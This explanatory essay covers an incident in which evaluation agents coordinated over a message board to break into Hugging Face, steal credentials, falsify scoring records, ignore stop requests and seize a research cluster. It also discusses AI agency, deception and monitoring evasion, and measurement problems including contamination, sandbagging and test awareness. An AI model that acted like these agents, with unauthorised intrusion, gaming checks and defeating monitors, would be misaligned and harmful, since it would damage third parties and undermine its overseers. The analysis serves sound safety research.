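OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. Many of the agents already had all they needed, and the attack did nothing for their scores. This could fairly be cited as evidence that models don't understand what they are doing. But the misunderstanding helped to cause the harm, because agents with a better grasp of their situation would have submitted the flag and stopped.

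The agents understood that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one explained why it was carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents declined to take part. One asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). METR found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

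The attack required tools, persistence and considerable skill, and the agents found security flaws that nobody had previously reported. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to find the message board and take part. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

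Rewards from earlier training probably played a part. OpenAI's separate technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the test environment, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training that allowed agents to cooperate.

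This explanation doesn't involve stories about rogue machines. The agents did call themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", though, and a supporter of the role-play view might suspect that they were acting out such a story. That remains possible, because METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine where the "motives" behind such incidents come from.

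### Rare acts and very many runs

Most agents never do anything of the kind, but companies run them very often. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and its users run it 10 million times. They should expect

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100$$

harmful acts. The calculation is the same whether the agent learned the behaviour from a novel, from a flawed reward or from its instructions.

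Knowing why an agent misbehaves helps predict whether it will misbehave at the same rate in a new setting. Suppose it misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and then in 1 of 1,000 attempts. If 1% of the tasks in a company's tests are impossible, the company will measure an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. If 22% of a customer's tasks are impossible, about the share of ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved, the rate rises to 22 in 100,000, or about 2,200 harmful acts in 10 million runs. If the agent instead misbehaves only when a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, the share of impossible tasks makes no difference, and the rate depends on how often the customer's real requests read that way.

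Testing alone is a slow way to find out how often a model acts harmfully. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a harmful act, and those runs would have to resemble its customers' runs. OpenAI's hundredfold difference between setups shows how much that resemblance matters. If it applied here, the 100 expected acts would fall to one under ChatGPT's normal setup, and a company that tested only that setup would badly underestimate what the same model might do in the company's own laboratory.

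### What counts as an agent

Loss of control is harder to explain as an accident. To stay out of people's control for long, a system would have to keep pursuing a goal as circumstances changed and people tried to stop it. A critic can reasonably say that this takes a real agent and that a text predictor isn't one, but whether that's right depends on what an agent is.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave one of the most permissive answers, a form of the interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald considered. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by asking what it would be rational to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. On his account, all that matters is whether these predictions succeed, so the way a system was trained can't rule out its having beliefs and desires. Someone who assumed that the ExploitGym agents wanted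 a passing score, and that they believed the scoring program would check their methods, could have predicted much of what they did.

Other philosophers require more for agency. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. If agency depends on learning from the results of one's own actions, there is a principled reason to exclude a base model, which learns only from existing text, but much less reason to exclude current agents, which have also been through reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how far a system pursues goals, how independently it acts,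 whether it can affect the world directly and how far ahead it plans. On this view, giving a chatbot access to email makes it more of an agent in one respect, even though its training hasn't changed.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets conditions chosen with danger in mind. The capable systems that concern him use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people and their surroundings. Human writing contains a lot of information about the uses of power, so training on it is more likely to help a system become strategically aware than to prevent it. The Hugging Face agents showed some signs of both planning and strategic awareness. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 showed interest in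 obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure in general. OpenAI says that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. The agents made these plans over days, but they did so for a test score, and the plans fall well short of a bid for lasting power.

Deception raises the same question. Peter Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2024) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov's stricter definition also requires an intent to mislead. In at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts, METR found that an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. The instances it found were small tests of a method for fooling the scoring program. A scoring program arguably has no beliefs, so fooling it isn't deception on a literal reading of Park's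 definition. The people at OpenAI who relied on the scores would still have misjudged what their models could do.

Intention can also be defined by behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) say that a model intends an outcome if it changes its response when that outcome is going to happen anyway. Suppose a model tells a user who reports having a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it suggests aspirin instead when the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then by this definition it had intended the user to call one. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test several families of models for this behaviour. The smallest models did worst at switching from one helpful answer to another, while GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly.

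The test is attractive because it needs no theory of what happens inside the model, but it is also easy to pass. A model that merely continued the conversation sensibly would stop recommending an ambulance once someone had called one. Ward and colleagues present their approach as a way to describe behaviour, and they accept that any conclusion about intention depends on the chosen definition. A description of behaviour may be enough to predict what an agent will do. The ExploitGym agents' task was to retrieve a flag, and many kept working after they had it, so by this test the flag was not their only goal. One of the main organisers among the agents also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once other agents found no link between its systems and their evaluation, although METR notes that this agent may have run out of budget.

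None of these accounts excludes current agents on the ground that they learned from text. Searle's argument would exclude them, but it would also exclude a program trained any other way.

### The difference a stable goal would make

Agency still affects how much harm a system could do. A system without stable goals may fail often, but its failures will tend to be scattered, and people can deal with them one at a time. Suppose monitoring covers 99% of the situations in which an agent could do harm. If 100 harmful acts occur at random, about one will escape notice. If the system is trying to avoid notice, it would look for the unmonitored 1% and act there, so all 100 might escape. A stable goal would also give a system a reason to behave well during tests and to resist attempts to change it, which would make it harder to find faults and train them away.

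This is the strongest reason to care whether a model's aims belong to a passing role. If an aim comes from a prompt and disappears when the conversation ends, the system has no continuing project for its developers to interrupt. Much of what happened in July is consistent with this. OpenAI says the group was not perfectly coherent, and its agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught them.

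But many agents can fail in the same way even if none of them has a stable goal. Copies of a model share the same training, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave is likely to lead others to do the same. The message board made this much worse. After one agent posted a working method for getting data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others used it, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined the attack.

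A project can also outlast the agents that work on it. The agent that started the message board passed its findings to another with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent assigned work to hundreds more. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. Each agent may have been playing a role that would end with its run, but later agents could still use the notes and stolen credentials.

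## How capability is measured without deciding what a system understands

Investigators could count the agents that broke into Hugging Face without deciding whether any of them understood what it was doing. People who test AI systems also separate what a system can do from whether it understands, an idea that goes back to 1950. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* starts with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would have required definitions of "machine" and "think". If he took them from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a game.

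In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Anyone can answer that question by playing the game enough times, whatever they believe about thought.

In *The threats to computing science*, a 1984 talk, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He accused Turing of confusing the field, although Turing had set the question aside too. Engineers can measure how deep a submarine dives and how far it travels, and the measurements don't depend on whether English speakers call this swimming.

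Turing's game is no longer much use as a measurement. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that modern language models pass some versions of it, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. It also tests whether a system can produce text that sounds like a person, the one ability that the imitation view readily grants to a language model. Later measures still test performance rather than thought, as Turing proposed, but use tasks that a system can't complete just by sounding human.

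### What it means to have a capability

Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something, such as play the piano, as meaning that she would do it if she tried. By the same analysis, an AI system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when someone sets it up to try.

"Reliably" excludes success by luck. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets about half right, but it has no ability to answer them. The reliability required depends on the purpose. A translator that is right nine times in ten may be fine for holiday emails but useless for contracts, while a model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts may already be a concern.

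The word "try" can describe a model's behaviour without implying anything about a mind. Suppose a model is asked for 48 + 27 and answers 75. If it is trying to add, its answer should change to 76 when the 27 becomes a 28, and stay at 75 when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model following an instruction to answer 75 to everything would fail the first check. Passing both checks shows that addition explains the model's answers better than the alternatives do, but not that the model knows what a number is.

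The conditional also distinguishes refusal from inability. A model that declines to write a fraudulent email hasn't tried to write one, so its refusal is no evidence that it can't. When safety training makes refusals more common, it may change only how often the model tries. In that case, a user who finds a prompt that gets past the refusal has uncovered an ability the model already had.

Morris and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, make the same separation in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Their first principle is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think seems to be a separate question from what it can do. Under their definition, a system could count as AGI without being conscious or thinking as people do.

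Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of that group, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The program Stockfish is Superhuman, but only at chess. Morris and colleagues rated the general chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, because the chatbots were competent at some tasks, such as short essays, but not at most. A system's grade doesn't depend on whether it learned from human writing.

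*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the levels come with requirements for future benchmarks but no set of tasks that anyone could run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), partly fills this gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

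Burnell and colleagues also say that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. But choosing the tasks requires some theory. A puzzle is a good test of reasoning only if it is hard to solve any other way, and a system might solve it from memory. Burnell and colleagues list this problem among the main sources of uncertainty in their scores. A researcher can observe that a system solved 80 puzzles out of 100, but has to argue that the puzzles test reasoning before calling the result a reasoning score.

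### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it, which avoids the need to name a model's faculties. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon refers only to human working time, and agents usually finish much faster. It is not the length of time an agent can work unattended, though people sometimes read it that way.

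METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

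$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent completes a task of length $t$, and $b$ determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses. If $b$ is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task can't be longer than about seven minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

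A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So something other than length determines much of what the model can do, and the horizon doesn't identify what that is.

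OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten that each take people eight hours. With $b = 1$, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be expected to solve six of them, and a model with a 24-hour horizon seven or eight. One or two lucky successes could therefore double the estimated horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

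METR has since added harder tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

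Critics think the measure was never a good guide to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. It also says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire could do in two hours, since an employee who already knew the project would be faster.

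The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, METR's figures still describe performance on METR's tasks, but forecasters have read too much into them.

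Reinforcement learning has improved the models most on work that a program can check, and METR's original tasks are all of that kind. A model's time horizon may therefore be longer on those tasks than on work that was not rewarded this way in training. This argument does not depend on whether the model understands software.

### When the test was in the training data

Training data affects measurement most directly when it contains the test itself. This is called contamination, and it can make a score almost meaningless. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model's training data included 40 of them with their answers. The model answers those 40 correctly from memory. It has to work out the other 60, and gets 18 of them right, or 30%. Its total score is 58%, almost twice its score on the questions it hadn't seen.

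If $c$ is the share of questions the model has seen and $S$ is its score as a fraction, and if it answers every seen question correctly, its ability on new questions is

$$a = \frac{S - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.58 - 0.40}{0.60} = 0.30$$

The calculation assumes that the seen questions were otherwise no easier or harder than the rest. It also needs a value for $c$, which people outside the company rarely know. Without it, a score of 58 could come from a model that had seen nothing and can answer 58% of new questions, or from one that had seen 58 questions and can't answer any others. An uncontaminated model that scored 45 would look worse than the contaminated model but would be much better at new questions.

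In this example, the training-data objection has the specific evidence it usually lacks, but that evidence only justifies lowering the score from 58% to 30%. The model still answered 18 questions correctly without having seen them, so it would be wrong to conclude that it could do nothing. It might also have solved about 12 of the seen questions without relying on memory.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and said that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

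Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, but the two faults don't simply cancel out. If a check accepts only the repair the project's programmers chose, a model that works out a different but correct repair will fail, while one that has memorized the original will pass. On problems like these, a rising score could reflect more memorization.

The most common remedy is to keep the questions private. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets because a model that has seen the solutions, or even the strategies, may pass without having the general ability. For this reason, they think the many good benchmarks that are fully public are unreliable. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified, so Burnell and colleagues also ask for an independent audit. Evaluators also normally have to send the questions to a company's servers to test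 a commercial model, which risks exposing them. METR requires providers of open-source models not to retain its private tasks.

Evaluators can also write new questions after a model's training data has been collected. This works until the questions circulate online and a later model trains on them. The new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the earlier score was inflated. Giving both sets to people who have seen neither would help show whether one set is harder.

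Evaluators can also change the names, the numbers or a crucial detail in the questions. In the example, they could change the numbers in the 40 seen questions. If the model then answered only 12, it had mostly memorised the answers. If it still answered all 40, it had probably learned a method from them, which is a real ability. Changing a crucial detail, as Ullman did with the bag of popcorn, is a harder test. A model that has memorised the original puzzle may repeat the old answer, and so do worse than on a puzzle it has never seen.

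### What a low score can mean

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, but a bad test can also hide an ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which comes from linguistics, to machines. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, thick gloves make a good pianist play badly without reducing her competence.

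An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives examples from animal research. Scientists once thought that gibbons didn't use tools, because the gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly adapted to picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed a test of whether they recognise themselves in a mirror because the mirrors were too small.

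The essay compares this to a discovery about GPT-3. The model often failed mathematical word problems, but could produce the steps to the right answer when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Its parameters were the same with either prompt. A researcher who had stopped after the first result would have underestimated the model, and could easily have blamed the failures on its being trained on text.

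Supporters of a model can abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the prompt. To prevent this, they should have to show that the model succeeds in a set-up that doesn't give away the answer. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, gave correct answers by reading the questioner's face and posture. A model can likewise get the right answer from hints in its prompt.

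The right set-up depends on what the result is for. A company that wants to know whether a model can answer its customers' letters should test it with the instructions and software it will actually use. Someone assessing misuse should look for the set-up that brings out the most ability, since an attacker will do that too. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

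A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. *This response avoids exceeding the government’s capability thresholds while still*, an online forum discussion, quotes a model as writing that it "may be unwise to demonstrate the full extent of my abilities". This is an anecdote, and one participant warned against reading much into the exact wording. The study that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, in which researchers told models to give wrong answers, does at least show that models can underperform when given a reason.

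Crude underperformance is easy to spot. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets about 25% right. A model that scores 5% must be picking out many of the right answers and avoiding them. But a model that underperformed only enough to score a believable 40% would leave no such sign in its score. Evaluators could look for other signs, such as hard questions answered correctly beside easy ones answered wrongly, or a score that jumps after a very small amount of further training. Neither is conclusive, because these systems have uneven abilities anyway and a little training can also teach them something new.

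### Where test scores run out

A test covers a sample of tasks, and people usually want to know about others. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula that makes the gap plain:

$$f|_A \approx g$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is an ability such as addition, and $A$ is the set of inputs on which the outputs of $f$ nearly match those of $g$. Suppose a model correctly adds 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of four-digit numbers. Statistics alone can then justify confidence about other four-digit sums, but not about twelve-digit sums, because the test sampled only four-digit numbers.

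To predict how a model will do on harder problems than those it was tested on, researchers need some idea of how it works. A model that adds column by column and carries the ones should be able to add longer numbers as long as it can keep track of the columns. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. That method gives the right answer only if the estimate is within about five of the true total. With twelve-digit numbers, getting that close would be almost as hard as doing the sum. Models using these two methods could therefore score the same on short sums but very differently on long ones.

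Turing set aside the question of how a system works, as did Morris and colleagues, but the question becomes relevant again when tests have to support predictions. The imitation view makes such predictions. Its mixed record counts against particular versions of it, but it is still sensible to ask what a model has learned. Morris and colleagues allow that research into models' internal workings may one day make it possible to measure processes as well as capabilities.

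Without such knowledge, people extrapolate from whatever regularity they can find. METR's curve relies on the regularity that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This holds well enough to give a trend, but GPT-5 reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others of the same length, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests can't replace trying a system on the actual work it will do.

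Propensity is harder to measure than capability. A driving test measures whether someone can drive reasonably well, even though the candidate knows it is a test, because she can't fake skills such as parallel parking. The test is poorly suited to finding out whether she will speed when she is late for work. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities, such as willingness to take risks, out of their list of ten faculties and say that developers need separate tools to measure them.

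A model that recognises a test can distort the measurement in the same way. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often in runs where it said it was being tested than in runs where it said the situation was real, though that difference alone doesn't prove that recognising a test changed its behaviour. A contrived scenario can also make misbehaviour look more common than it is. More realistic tests would help, and so would watching what models do in real use, although some of the harm may already have happened by then.

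No capability score can show whether a system has experiences or whether it matters morally how people treat it. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness and sentience, the ability to have feelings, out of their levels, partly because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in machines. A system could reach their highest level and feel nothing. Few people worry about switching off Stockfish, although it plays chess better than any human. A low score doesn't rule out feelings either, since a mouse can suffer but would fail every test in this section.

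Dijkstra's comparison with submarines is less helpful when the question is whether a machine can suffer. Whether a submarine swims is a question about a word, and the answer doesn't change how people should treat submarines. But if a machine could suffer, people might have duties towards it, however well or badly it performed.
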